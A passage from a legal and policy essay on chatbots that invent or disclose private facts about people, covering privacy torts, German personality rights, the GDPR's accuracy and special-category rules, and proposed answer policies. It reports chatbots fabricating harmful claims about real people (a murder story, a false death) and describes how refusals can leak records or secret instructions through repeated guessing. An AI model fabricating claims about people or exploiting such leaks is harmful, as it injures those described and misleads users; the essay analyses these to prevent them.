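Nobody at the chatbot's developer chose to write about Dana, whereas the writer in *Quigley* chose to write about the couple. Keren-Paz argues that liability for violating at least sexual privacy should be strict, meaning that it shouldn't depend on intention or care, and notes that the Supreme Court said in passing in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that liability for misuse of private information is strict. If liability is strict, Dana wouldn't have to prove the kind of fault that makes American claims so difficult. But a passing remark doesn't bind later courts, and the developer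 could still argue that automatically producing a sentence at a user's request isn't a "use" of private information. Dana would probably pass the first stage of the test, since the subject is her health, but it would be harder to show that the developer is the one who misused the information.

### Intimate fakes, including labelled ones

The closest scholarship concerns deepfakes. Moosavian writes that no deepfake case has yet reached the English courts under this tort, but she thinks the tort must logically extend to deepfakes because it already covers false text. Sceptics object that a deepfake is a fictional depiction, so it can't reveal a hidden truth. Moosavian replies that the courts have already answered this objection in decisions such as *McKennitt* and *Quigley*. Covering a chatbot's answers would require a smaller extension, since they are text. However, courts regard images as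 especially intrusive, and Moosavian expects claims over non-sexual deepfakes, including those about someone's health, to be weaker.

Keren-Paz goes further and tentatively argues that people who distribute intimate fakes should be liable even if the images are labelled as fake. He cites a survey in which people still considered labelled deepfakes harmful and deserving of punishment. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub could tell that the body in a fake video of her wasn't hers, but she still ended up in hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and began to censor herself online.

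He also cites psychological research from the 1980s in which saying that Jeanie did *not* slap her little brother damaged her reputation about as much as saying that she did. If denials can do this, a small notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may not undo the effect of a diagnosis. A chatbot could even harm Dana by stating, unprompted, that there is no evidence she has bipolar disorder.

The argument for imposing liability even when a fake is labelled is weaker for text. A sexual fake wrongs the person it shows largely by humiliating them, whether or not anyone believes it. Keren-Paz himself sees a risk of censorship, because a claim that its author openly calls false partly resembles opinion or fantasy. He would impose liability for distributing an intimate fake, but not for making one purely for one's own use. A clearly labelled short story about Dana's illness might deserve more protection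 than a labelled sexual image of her. A confident factual answer with a general disclaimer beneath it deserves less protection than the story, because the disclaimer doesn't tell the reader which claims are invented.

### German personality rights and automated text

German courts can address similar cases under the general right of personality, which protects both private life and reputation. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice applied it to Google's autocomplete (case VI ZR 269/12). When users typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". He said he had no connection with either.

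Google argued that the suggestions only reflected what other users had searched for. The court held that readers could take the suggestions to mean that a real connection existed, and that the suggestions violated his personality right if there was no such connection. But Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, and was generally liable only if it failed to act after learning of a violation. It would again be important for someone in Dana's position to discover the false claim and report it.

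A more recent decision on AI-written summaries is stricter. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements in its AI overviews about companies (LG München I, 2026). According to the published headnotes, the overviews are the operator's own content rather than search results, so the operator can't rely on the legal protections for companies that host or link to other people's material.

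Another German court had already ruled against a chatbot's developer. Campact, a campaigning association, complained that xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely stated on X that it received government money. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the association based its claim on its personality rights, and in September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg granted a preliminary injunction that prohibited xAI from repeating the statement through Grok's account. The claimants in Munich and Hamburg were organisations, so neither court had to consider an invented illness or affair.

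## Data protection and the duty to be accurate

In the European Union or the UK, Dana could complain to a data protection authority instead of suing. Her complaint would be that the chatbot's developer had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of information about people, of which the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Complaining costs little, and she wouldn't have to show that the falsehood reached a large audience or made anyone think less of her. The authority can also order a company to change its system. Binns and Edwards expect victims to care more about keeping a falsehood out of future answers than about damages, which may be minimal.

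Data protection law also covers errors too minor to support a tort claim. A clickbait website once quoted Binns on whether a robot might replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. He had no memory of speaking to the site, which also said he worked at the wrong university. He and Edwards assume a language model wrote the quotation. It revealed nothing private and probably did his reputation little harm, but it was false information about him.

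### Why false information counts

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition doesn't mention truth, and adding a truth requirement would conflict with Article 5(1)(d), which requires companies to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. If only true information were personal data, no personal data could be inaccurate, and nobody could demand a correction. In case E, where the clinic mixed up two patients, Dana would lose her rights over the diagnosis in her file because of the clinic's own mistake. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in a joint 2007 opinion that information need not be true or proven to be personal data.

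Opinions and assessments also count as personal data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *X v Russmedia Digital* (2025), the court restated that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

Even a statistical guess about someone can lead to a data protection claim. The Austrian postal service once used population statistics to estimate people's party preferences, and one man was upset to learn that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular party, though it hadn't shared the estimate with anyone. His case, *Österreichische Post*, reached the CJEU in 2023, where the questions were only about compensation. The estimate was based on facts about other people like him, much as a chatbot's invented diagnosis is.

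The GDPR therefore matches Le Morvan and Schneider's view on one point, since its central concept covers falsehoods. But as with the English tort, someone who thinks only truths can reduce privacy could still accept the whole regulation, because a company can break its rules without anyone learning anything.

### Whether the answer is about Dana

Jansen holds that an invented statement is personal data only if it appears factual. The definition of personal data has no exception for fiction, so this condition would have to come from the words "relating to". The condition might be right for a comic poem that a user requests about a friend who is king of the moon, since the poem contains the friend's name but hardly any information about him. It makes no difference in case C, where the chatbot answered a factual question in a factual tone.

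A better objection to calling the answer personal data is that it may not refer to Dana. Binns and Edwards discuss the sentence "Mia Müller has lied". Suppose no Mia Müller is mentioned in the training text, and the model produces the sentence only because "Mia" and "Müller" appear separately there in sentences about liars. Binns and Edwards are willing to accept that the output then refers to nobody and isn't personal data, even if real Mia Müllers exist.

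This fits a user who types a random name to see what happens, but it fits Dana's employer badly, because the employer asks about a particular applicant, reads the answer as a statement about her and may reject her because of it. That effect links the answer to her, whatever the name stood for inside the model. If that is right, the same sentence could be personal data in one conversation and not in another. Such dependence on context is normal in data protection. For example, the note "the tall one was late again" identifies somebody only to readers who know who was in the room.

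### A false advert about a woman's sex life

Article 9 gives stronger protection to special category data, which include data about health, sex life, sexual orientation and religion. It prohibits processing these data unless an exception applies. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including disclosing them.

The Russmedia case tested whether false information can belong to this category. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her phone number and photographs that the advertiser used without her consent. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, removed the advertisement within an hour of hearing from her, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second court sided with Russmedia, and a third asked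 the CJEU for guidance.

In December 2025 the CJEU held that data about someone's sex life remain sensitive even when they are untrue and harmful. It reasoned that Article 9 is meant to give extra protection where processing could interfere especially seriously with private life. For the same reason, it had already extended the article to data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly, through deduction or cross-referencing. A false advert that leads strangers to call a woman about sex interferes with her private life at least as much as a true one would.

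The CJEU had taken a similar view in July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a case about Facebook's collection of data on its users' visits to other websites. The Court said that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. Both points help Dana, because the developer of her chatbot had no interest in her health. Under the formal ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21*, the information can also concern anyone, not only a user of the service.

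The sentence about falsehood in *Russmedia* mentions only sex life and sexual orientation, but it would be hard to justify a different rule for health, which the same article protects in the same words. The photographs and phone number in the advert were true, while in case C the only true element may be Dana's name. A court could treat this difference as relevant, although the CJEU classified the claim about the woman's sex life separately from her contact details.

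An invented murder conviction falls under Article 10 instead. Article 10, as quoted in the CJEU's *Case C-199/24* (2026), lets organisations process data on criminal convictions only under official control or where the law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Neither *Russmedia* nor the *Meta* ruling was about Article 10, so Holmen would have to argue that their reasoning also covers a conviction that never happened.

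If an invention counts as special category data, the usual exceptions don't fit. Dana hasn't explicitly consented. Another exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves, and it might let a chatbot repeat a diagnosis that Dana had announced in a newspaper interview. It can't cover a diagnosis she never had or mentioned, so in this respect the law is stricter about inventing an illness than about repeating a real one.

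### From a marketplace to a model provider

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. The CJEU held that Russmedia was a controller jointly with the advertiser, even though it hadn't written the advert and didn't know it was false. Russmedia published adverts for its own commercial purposes, and its terms of use allowed it to copy, modify, distribute and pass on their content. It also set the conditions under which adverts appeared and let people post them anonymously. The Court added that a marketplace operator can't escape responsibility just because it didn't determine what an advert said.

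On this reasoning, a chatbot's developer looks like a controller, and an easier case than Russmedia because no advertiser wrote the text. The developer designs the system, runs it for profit and decides how answers appear. The employer that typed the question is probably a controller too, since it wants the answer for a hiring decision. Joint controllers needn't be equally responsible, and the CJEU said that each one's share depends on the circumstances.

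According to the CJEU's press release, *Data protection* (2025), this finding means that a marketplace must identify adverts containing sensitive data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person they describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. A developer under the same duty would have to catch every answer that attributes an illness to a named person. It could hardly ask someone like Dana for consent each time, so in practice it would have to withhold the answer.

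There are good reasons to doubt that the duties carry over in full. LexBlog warns against generalizing from a severe breach of privacy on very specific facts. Several features made Russmedia a controller, and Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, finds it unclear how many of them another service would need to share, although the Court seems to list them as alternatives. A company with more modest terms of use might not count as a controller.

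Another difference is that the chatbot's answer went to one employer. Much of the Court's concern was that anyone on the internet could see and copy the advert, so the woman might never get rid of it. The answer's smaller audience makes the interference less serious, though the employer's opinion may be the one that matters most to Dana.

Screening is also difficult. Mondaq's *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms* raises the objection that "personal data" and "sensitive data" are so broad that automatic filters will miss some adverts and block many harmless ones. A chatbot's answers can be harder to screen because it often displays them as it writes, whereas an advert is finished before anybody reads it. But developers already screen answers for other dangerous content, so a court may not accept that screening for diagnoses of named people is impossible.

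Developers' best argument is an analogy with search engines. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU accepted that a search engine can't check every page it links to for sensitive data. The prohibition in Article 9 applies to it only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means after someone asks it to remove a link. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI might hope for the same leniency that search engines get under the GDPR.

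The comparison with search engines works reasonably well when a chatbot summarises a page that names Dana's illness, but badly when it invents a fact. The CJEU was lenient with search engines because they only help users find pages that other people write, and in case C there is no page. EU law's immunity for companies that host other people's content is even less useful to a developer. It protects services that store what users provide, and Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that language models don't qualify. Even if they did, *Russmedia* holds that a controller can't use that immunity to escape its GDPR duties.

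The part of *Russmedia* about what counts as sensitive data therefore seems to apply readily to model providers, but it is much less certain that the part about checking everything in advance does. Neither part binds British courts. Woods notes that they may take account of CJEU judgments made since 2021 but don't have to follow them.

### In the weights or only in the answer

If the chatbot's answer is personal data, the developer processed personal data when it sent the answer to the employer. There is a separate dispute about whether the model itself contains personal data between conversations. If Dana's data are in the weights, she may be able to insist that the developer change or even delete the model, but if they exist only in answers, her rights cover only those answers.

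In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. Binns and Edwards summarise its reasoning in three steps. First, models hold fragments such as "M", "ia" and "Mü", not sentences about people. Second, training turns any personal data into abstract mathematical representations, which lose the reference to individuals. Third, if "Mü" and "ller" often occur together, that is a pattern in the German language, not information about somebody called Müller.

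Binns and Edwards reject all three. Tokens are often whole words, and some OpenAI models treat "Müller" as a single token. More importantly, a model represents each token differently depending on its context. Thomas Müller and Gerd Müller are both famous German footballers, and "Müller" in a sentence about a goal gets a different representation depending on which first name came up earlier. Abstract numbers can also be personal data. An encrypted medical file looks like nonsense but is still personal data for anyone with the key. And patterns in language often contain facts about people. "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is often followed by "Obama", which is both a linguistic pattern and a fact about him.

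Their rebuttal is convincing about facts a model has memorised, because a model that can reliably produce a man's date of birth contains that date in every sense that matters to him. But they concede that the Hamburg authority may be right about people with no online presence, so the authority's paper is stronger on invented facts than on memorised ones. In case C, the weights contain general patterns about illnesses and names, and nothing in them is about Dana until somebody types her name.

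The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that models trained on personal data cannot all be treated as anonymous and must be assessed case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, given all the means somebody might reasonably use, that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training text directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

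This test suits case A, where a leaked patient list went into training and an ordinary question brought out Dana's entry. The model isn't anonymous, and Dana can argue that it holds her data. The test helps little in case C because it checks for information about people whose data the developer used in training. A model could pass and still invent illnesses for people whose names weren't in its training data.

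The Hamburg authority accepted that people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs. So on either view, the false diagnosis is personal data once it appears on the employer's screen.

### How accurate an answer must be

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". In the Holmen complaint, noyb (2025) relied on both requirements, arguing that the murder story was false and that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent it. It also quoted OpenAI's terms, which say that output may not accurately reflect real people, and read them as an admission that the model can't comply.

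The reference to purposes gives developers a possible defence. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU treated a trainee accountant's wrong exam answers as accurate data, because an exam is meant to record what the candidate knew at the time. He therefore had no right to correct them afterwards. By the same logic, a saved chat in which ChatGPT called Holmen a murderer is an accurate record of what ChatGPT wrote, even though the claim is false.

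Under the 2024 position on generative AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. A model that helps game designers think up storylines needn't produce accurate statements about people, but one that summarises customers' complaints must. General chatbots do both kinds of work, and a developer can't easily say that its chatbot is for creative writing if it also advertises it as a way to find things out. Dana's employer wanted a fact for a hiring decision, which on the regulator's approach calls for a high standard of accuracy.

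In May 2024, a task force that the European Data Protection Board had set up to coordinate investigations of ChatGPT concluded that the accuracy principle applied even though the purpose of the processing was to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide facts. It thought users were likely to take the answers as accurate, including those about individuals.

The burden of proof may matter more than the standard. Controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles, and under *Russmedia* this includes showing that the data are accurate. When the chatbot names an illness at random, the developer has no evidence that the claim is accurate. This is true even in case D, where Dana happens to have bipolar disorder, because only she or her doctor could prove it. A lucky guess is a complete defence under defamation law, but a data protection authority could still fault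 the developer for having no grounds for the claim.

### Blocking instead of correcting

People can ask a controller to correct inaccurate data about them under Article 16, and to erase data under Article 17 on grounds that include unlawful processing. Both rights depend on the controller having something to correct or erase.

In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block data in answers to certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking would leave the false information in the system, and says OpenAI couldn't block the birthday without blocking everything else about the person.

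Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, had a similar experience in 2023. ChatGPT was telling people that he was dead, and he asked OpenAI to erase his data. He reported that OpenAI responded with a filter that stopped ChatGPT from answering prompts containing his name. Hanff thought this was inadequate and demanded that the company delete its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, along with the training data about him. Binns and Edwards say that, unsurprisingly, this doesn't seem to have happened. But the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several consumer protection cases, so the idea isn't absurd.

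A filter on a name has gaps. As Binns and Edwards explain, a controller can check a database by running every possible query, but users can phrase a question to a chatbot in endless ways. "Who is the privacy advocate who died?" doesn't contain Hanff's name. The filter also hides true and useful information about Hanff, and it affects other people called Alexander Hanff. For a private person like Dana, who doesn't need a chatbot to describe her career, a block may be close to what she wants.

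noyb's objection that hidden false data remain in the system is strong if the model has memorised something false. In case E, the clinic's mistake is in the training text and perhaps in the weights, and a filter leaves it there. The objection is weaker for a guess. The chatbot that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday held no single false date for anyone to correct, and deleting one would have left it to choose another.

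Some engineers now treat this as a problem of its own. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of privacy threats for designers of generative AI. It includes "fabrication", the disclosure of invented personal data as if they were accurate. According to the catalogue, such data leave no records that anyone could access, correct or erase. Fabrication appears under data disclosure, next to leaks of real information, and not only under failures to comply with the law. This classification doesn't settle the philosophical argument, but designers who work through the catalogue have to consider invention as a privacy risk.

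Strictly speaking, one record does exist, because the provider usually saves the conversation. In Holmen's case the chat was still available at a permanent link when noyb complained. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to have the output deleted, to order OpenAI to adjust its model so that it produced accurate results about him, and to restrict the use of his data in the meantime. Deleting the chat is easy. Adjusting the model is harder, and no search of OpenAI's records could prove that it had worked. (The section on training and testing discusses the technical options.)

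The lack of a stored falsehood doesn't excuse the developer, though. The developer processes personal data each time the model writes about someone, and the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a system both when they design it and when they run it. If nobody can correct an invented fact afterwards, the duty to take reasonable steps has to be a duty to make such inventions rare in the first place. Regulators can check this by testing the system, even though individuals have no stored entry to check.

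Asking for erasure also suits Dana better than asking for a correction. As in an English privacy claim, she doesn't have to say whether she is ill, because Article 9 applies either way.

### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. noyb's lawyers dismiss this as an attempt to get around the law. One of them, Kleanthi Sardeli, said that adding a disclaimer that you don't comply with the law "does not make the law go away".

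How accurate personal data must be depends on the purpose it is used for, and a notice can help define that purpose. If a company sells a program as a writer of fiction and marks every answer as fiction, the program's statements about real people may be accurate enough for that purpose. A small-print notice under a confident answer helps much less, because it doesn't identify which claims are invented.

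The ChatGPT task force took a similar view. It wanted companies to explain that the answers come from a probabilistic process of limited reliability, but said that this was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Binns and Edwards, who wrote before any final guidance appeared, thought the remedies under discussion were too weak. They pointed out that disclaimers are already widespread, and that people will believe models more as the models improve and become part of search engines.

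Article 9's prohibition on processing health data also has no exception for data that come with a disclaimer. If an invented diagnosis counts as health data, telling the employer that it might be wrong doesn't make up for the lack of Dana's consent.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

The Holmen complaint was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway. It argued that the Norwegian authority could deal with the American company directly because OpenAI's Dublin office was small, consisted mostly of sales staff and had no real control over the model. It also accused the Irish authority of "protection by inaction". According to noyb's record of the case, the Irish authority had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025.

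Italy's data protection authority acted sooner, briefly banning ChatGPT in spring 2023 and giving inaccurate personal data as one of the reasons. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI appealed. The fine has little bearing on invented facts because the authority announced it on other grounds, including the lack of an adequate legal basis for training, poor transparency, a data breach that OpenAI hadn't reported and missing age checks.

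EU lawmakers are negotiating changes to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the national governments agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so false statements would still be covered. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, where noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on privacy. In mid-November, an article by Muna Turki listed under netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned.

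The most controversial clause concerns AI. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the governments' text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", which noyb calls "digital expropriation". noyb is campaigning against the clause, so its description isn't neutral. But even on that description, the change mainly concerns whether a company may use the data. The duty of accuracy is separate, so a company entitled to train on Dana's data would still have to answer for a false statement about her, unless the final text weakened that duty too.

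### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is a poor guide to which of the five answers about Dana are objectionable.

| Case | Is the diagnosis accurate? | Could the developer show that it is? | Is it health data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a true memory | Yes | Perhaps, from the leaked list | Yes |
| B, a true inference | Yes | Only that it is likely | Yes |
| C, a false invention | No | No | Yes |
| D, a true invention | Yes | No | Yes |
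| E, a false record | No | No, though the list would seem to support it | Yes |

Case A is the case most people would readily call a privacy violation, but it also best satisfies the duty of accuracy, because the diagnosis is correct, up to date and supported by a medical record. If noyb had complained on behalf of Dana in case A instead of Holmen, an argument based only on Article 5(1)(d) would have failed.

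Pressing a company to be accurate could even make matters worse, because one way to stop a model from guessing people's illnesses is to give it their real medical histories. The accuracy principle doesn't rule this out, although other GDPR rules do, including the principle that organisations should collect no more data than they need. A correct answer is usually the remedy for a wrong birthday or job title, but a correct diagnosis may be what the person wanted to keep from her employer.

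Article 9 works better, because it treats all five answers as health data and requires the company to have had grounds for disclosing them. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between them. A developer that leaked a patient list and one whose model made a bad guess have both processed health data without consent, although the first has exposed something real about Dana. Authorities can account for the difference when setting fines, and courts can do so when awarding compensation. In *Österreichische Post*, the CJEU held that a claimant must prove actual damage, but that it needn't reach any threshold of seriousness. Dana could therefore claim for distress over a single answer seen by one person, if she found out about it.

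## What a model should say when asked about someone's private life

Courts and regulators usually deal with a chatbot's answer long after somebody has read it. By then the employer considering Dana may have hired another applicant, so developers need to decide in advance how their models should respond to questions about people's health, sex lives and finances.

A model has good reason to decline to answer when it has no evidence, and the honest reply is then "I don't know." It should also decline when the matter is private, however good the evidence is.

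### Why a model needs both reasons

The table compares how three simple policies would handle the employer's question about Dana's health.

| Case | Answer whenever there is evidence | Withhold real records only | Decline health questions about private people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a true memory | Names the illness | Declines | Declines |
| B, a true inference | Names the illness, perhaps with a caveat | Names the illness | Declines |
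| C, a false invention | Declines | Names an illness | Declines |
| D, a true invention | Declines | Names the illness | Declines |
| E, a false record | Names an illness | Declines | Declines |

Even a perfectly accurate model would expose Dana in case A, because the diagnosis on the leaked list is correct. Reducing hallucination could make that problem worse, since employers would have more reason to believe the answer. A model that only withheld real records would still invent illnesses in cases C and D.

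Declining to answer works in all five cases, but only because the question is about a private person's health. Privacy is no reason to decline when someone asks where Adam Kalai wrote his dissertation, so a model that doesn't know can avoid a wrong answer only by saying "I don't know."

This suggests a two-step rule. The model first decides whether the question concerns a private matter, using only the question, the person's public role and anything the person has chosen to publish about it. If the matter is private, the model declines without looking any further. Otherwise, it answers as far as its sources allow and admits that it doesn't know the rest. The rule also covers details nobody requested, so if the employer asks only where Dana used to work, the answer should leave out her health.

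What counts as private depends partly on who is asking. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that each social context has its own norms about who may share what information with whom. For example, a patient can tell her doctor about an illness without making it appropriate for her employer to know. A chatbot usually can't check whether it is talking to the doctor or the employer, so the safest default is to treat everyone who asks about a named person as a stranger to that person.

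### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, tells them to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (OpenAI, 2025, version of 27 October). Neither users nor companies that build products on the models can switch this rule off. For public figures, a model may give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, it should provide the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number.

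The rule would cover the leaked patient list in case A. It doesn't mention invented claims, and its examples concern contact details and things like credit card numbers, not health. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" and wrong medication doses as examples of mistakes in carrying out a task. So OpenAI seems to treat an invented illness as an error, much as noyb treated the invented murders in the Holmen complaint, and leaves open whether it is also a privacy matter.

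A separate guideline covers uncertainty. It ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. This is sensible for most questions, but in case A the confident right answer is the one that exposes Dana. The privacy rule has to override the ranking, and in the Model Spec it does, because it carries more authority. The guideline also tells the model to consider what a wrong answer could cost the user. If Dana's diagnosis is wrong, the employer loses a good applicant, but Dana loses a job. (The passage on factual errors refers more broadly to real-world harm.)

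That passage also tells a model that lacks confidence to use a tool to gather more information, hedge its answer, or explain that it can't give a confident one. Searching would be a mistake for a question about Dana's health, because it could turn up the leaked list. If, as Munch argues, people have a right against wrongful inquiry, the search itself could also wrong her. So the model needs to decide whether the matter is private before it tries to become more certain.

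OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec twice, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions such as "What was Dana treated for in 2019?" The notes on the two revisions don't mention a change to the privacy rule.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and wants Claude to serve its users while giving weight to the interests of third parties, which would presumably include Dana. But it also warns that, from its perspective, "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

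According to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution's section on honesty asks Claude to be truthful and calibrated, among other things. A calibrated model is only as confident as its evidence justifies. That would rule out the invented diagnosis in case C, since a model that knows nothing about Dana has no reason to think she is more likely to have the illness than anyone else in the population. Calibration doesn't help in case A, where the model could be confident about her illness and right, so honesty about uncertainty can't replace a judgment about privacy.

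Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### How a refusal can give the answer away

A model that refused to answer only when it had a real record would reveal that the record exists. Suppose employers ask about 1,000 people, and the training data contain a leaked psychiatric record for 100 of them. The model refuses in 95% of those cases and discloses the diagnosis in the rest. It also refuses for 20% of the other 900 people, perhaps because the question sounds sensitive, and otherwise replies that it has no information.

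The model then refuses for 95 people with records and 180 without, which makes 275 refusals. The chance that a refusal concerns someone with a record is

P(record | refusal) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.095/0.275 ≈ 35%.

An employer who understood the system could therefore raise the estimate from 10% to about 35% without learning anything else about the applicant. Applicants for whom the model reports no information are free of suspicion, which makes those it refuses to discuss stand out more.

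Repeated questions can make the leak much worse. Each refusal multiplies the odds that a record exists by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the employer rewords the question and each response is independent, two refusals raise the chance to about 71% and three to about 92%. Real refusals aren't fully independent, so these figures are upper estimates. The employer could also ask about one illness at a time. If the model replied that it had no information about diabetes or asthma but refused to discuss bipolar disorder, that one refusal would be enough to point to bipolar disorder.

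OpenAI describes the same problem for confidential instructions. Suppose a model has secret instructions never to use a particular word. If it refuses every question about its instructions, users learn nothing from a refusal. But if it refuses only when a user guesses correctly, the user can find the word by guessing until it refuses.

Refusals leak nothing if the model refuses equally often for people with and without records, because a refusal then doesn't change the odds that someone has a record. A model could refuse 20% of the time for everyone, but it would then reveal 80 of the 100 diagnoses. It is better to refuse nearly always, for everyone, so the decision must depend on the topic of the question and not on what the model has found.

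The model also has to use the same wording whether or not it has a record. If it wrote "this is private" when it had one and "I don't know" when it didn't, each reply would be honest, but anyone comparing the replies could tell exactly which applicants it had records on. In all five of Dana's cases, the model can say, "I don't answer questions about the health of private individuals, whether or not I have any information." "I don't know" would be untrue in case A, and "I can't share her medical details" would suggest in case C that there were details to share. Even with identical wording, a chatbot can reveal that it has a record if it displays the sites it has visited or takes longer to refuse when it has found something.

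A firm rule is better here than case-by-case judgment. Askell and colleagues accept that rules make more sense when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. If a model judged each applicant's case separately and let what it had found influence that judgment, employers could benefit from asking again.

### When a denial would help

Denying false rumours can also reveal private facts. Suppose users ask about 100 rumours concerning private people's health, of which 30 are true. The model denies 60 of the 70 false ones and declines to comment on the remaining 40. Of those 40, 30 are true, so a rumour the model won't comment on has a 75% chance of being true, up from 30% before the user asked. Each denial helps one person but makes the model's silence about others more revealing.

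A model rarely has good evidence that a private person is healthy, so many of its denials would be guesses. Whether a rumour is true or false, the model can reply, "I don't confirm or deny rumours about a private person's health, and a rumour on its own is weak evidence." This helps the person somewhat by discouraging the user from believing the rumour.

The model can safely go beyond a neutral reply when the person has publicly denied the story or an official finding has settled it. If someone asks whether Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons, a neutral reply would be cruel. A better answer is: "No. ChatGPT made that story up in 2024. Holmen has spoken publicly about it, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime." This answer relies on what he chose to make public. If the model refuses to answer about someone else, the user therefore learns only that no public denial exists, which they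 could have found out anyway.

People who stay silent about a rumour may still look worse than those who deny it. The celebrity in *XJA v News Group* faced that pressure with no chatbot involved, and a model adds little to it by repeating published denials. A model should repeat a denial only when the user has raised the rumour, because an unprompted denial can introduce the story to people who had never heard it.

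Blocking someone's name at their request needs similar care. If a chatbot breaks off with an unusual error whenever a user types the name, users learn that this person has complained about something. A refusal in the usual words wouldn't reveal that.

### Sample answers to hard cases

Suppose a senator, Maria Lind, has announced that she has breast cancer, and a voter asks how ill she is. Refusing to answer wouldn't protect her privacy, because she made the illness public herself. But she didn't publish her whole medical history, and a model discussing her cancer can easily invent a stage or a prognosis. A good answer keeps to what she disclosed: "Lind announced in March that she had breast cancer, and in June she said that her treatment had finished. I haven't found any statement from her about the outlook." The answer should link to her statements. OpenAI likewise recommends citations for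 any personal data a model provides.

A question that presupposes a diagnosis is harder to refuse, because the refusal can seem to confirm it. If the employer asks what doctors treated Dana for in 2019, "I can't tell you what they treated her for" implies that they treated her for something. The model could reply, "I don't discuss private individuals' health. Please don't take that as a sign that she has had any treatment." Denying the premise would also be a mistake, because "she wasn't ill in 2019" discloses information about her health, as any denial would.

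The employer may then ask for a best guess. The model should reply, "I won't estimate that, even roughly. If the job has particular demands, you could describe them to every applicant." OpenAI ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but "she probably has bipolar disorder" would still be unacceptable. In case C it is false, because if 1% of people have the disorder and the model has no information about Dana, she almost certainly doesn't have it. In case B "probably" may be accurate, and the answer would still expose her. Even perfectly calibrated guesses would reveal private information, because an estimate of 1% for most applicants and 60% for Dana would give the employer nearly everything the model had worked out.

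Attributing a guess to someone else doesn't make it harmless either. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI recommends citing published reports and noting that neither company has confirmed them. That is good practice for a takeover, but writing "some posts suggest that she has bipolar disorder" about a private person spreads the claim just as widely as stating it outright would, with less responsibility for it.

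People who ask about themselves have the strongest claim to an answer, but the model can't tell whether the person typing "I'm Dana" is Dana or Dana's employer. It could reply: "I can't verify who you are, so I treat this like any other question about a named person's health. You can ask the company that operates this service what data it has about you, and I can help you write that request." This caution applies only to facts from outside the conversation. If a user mentions her own bipolar disorder and asks about the side effects of lithium, the model should answer, because doing so reveals nothing about her that she hasn't already written.

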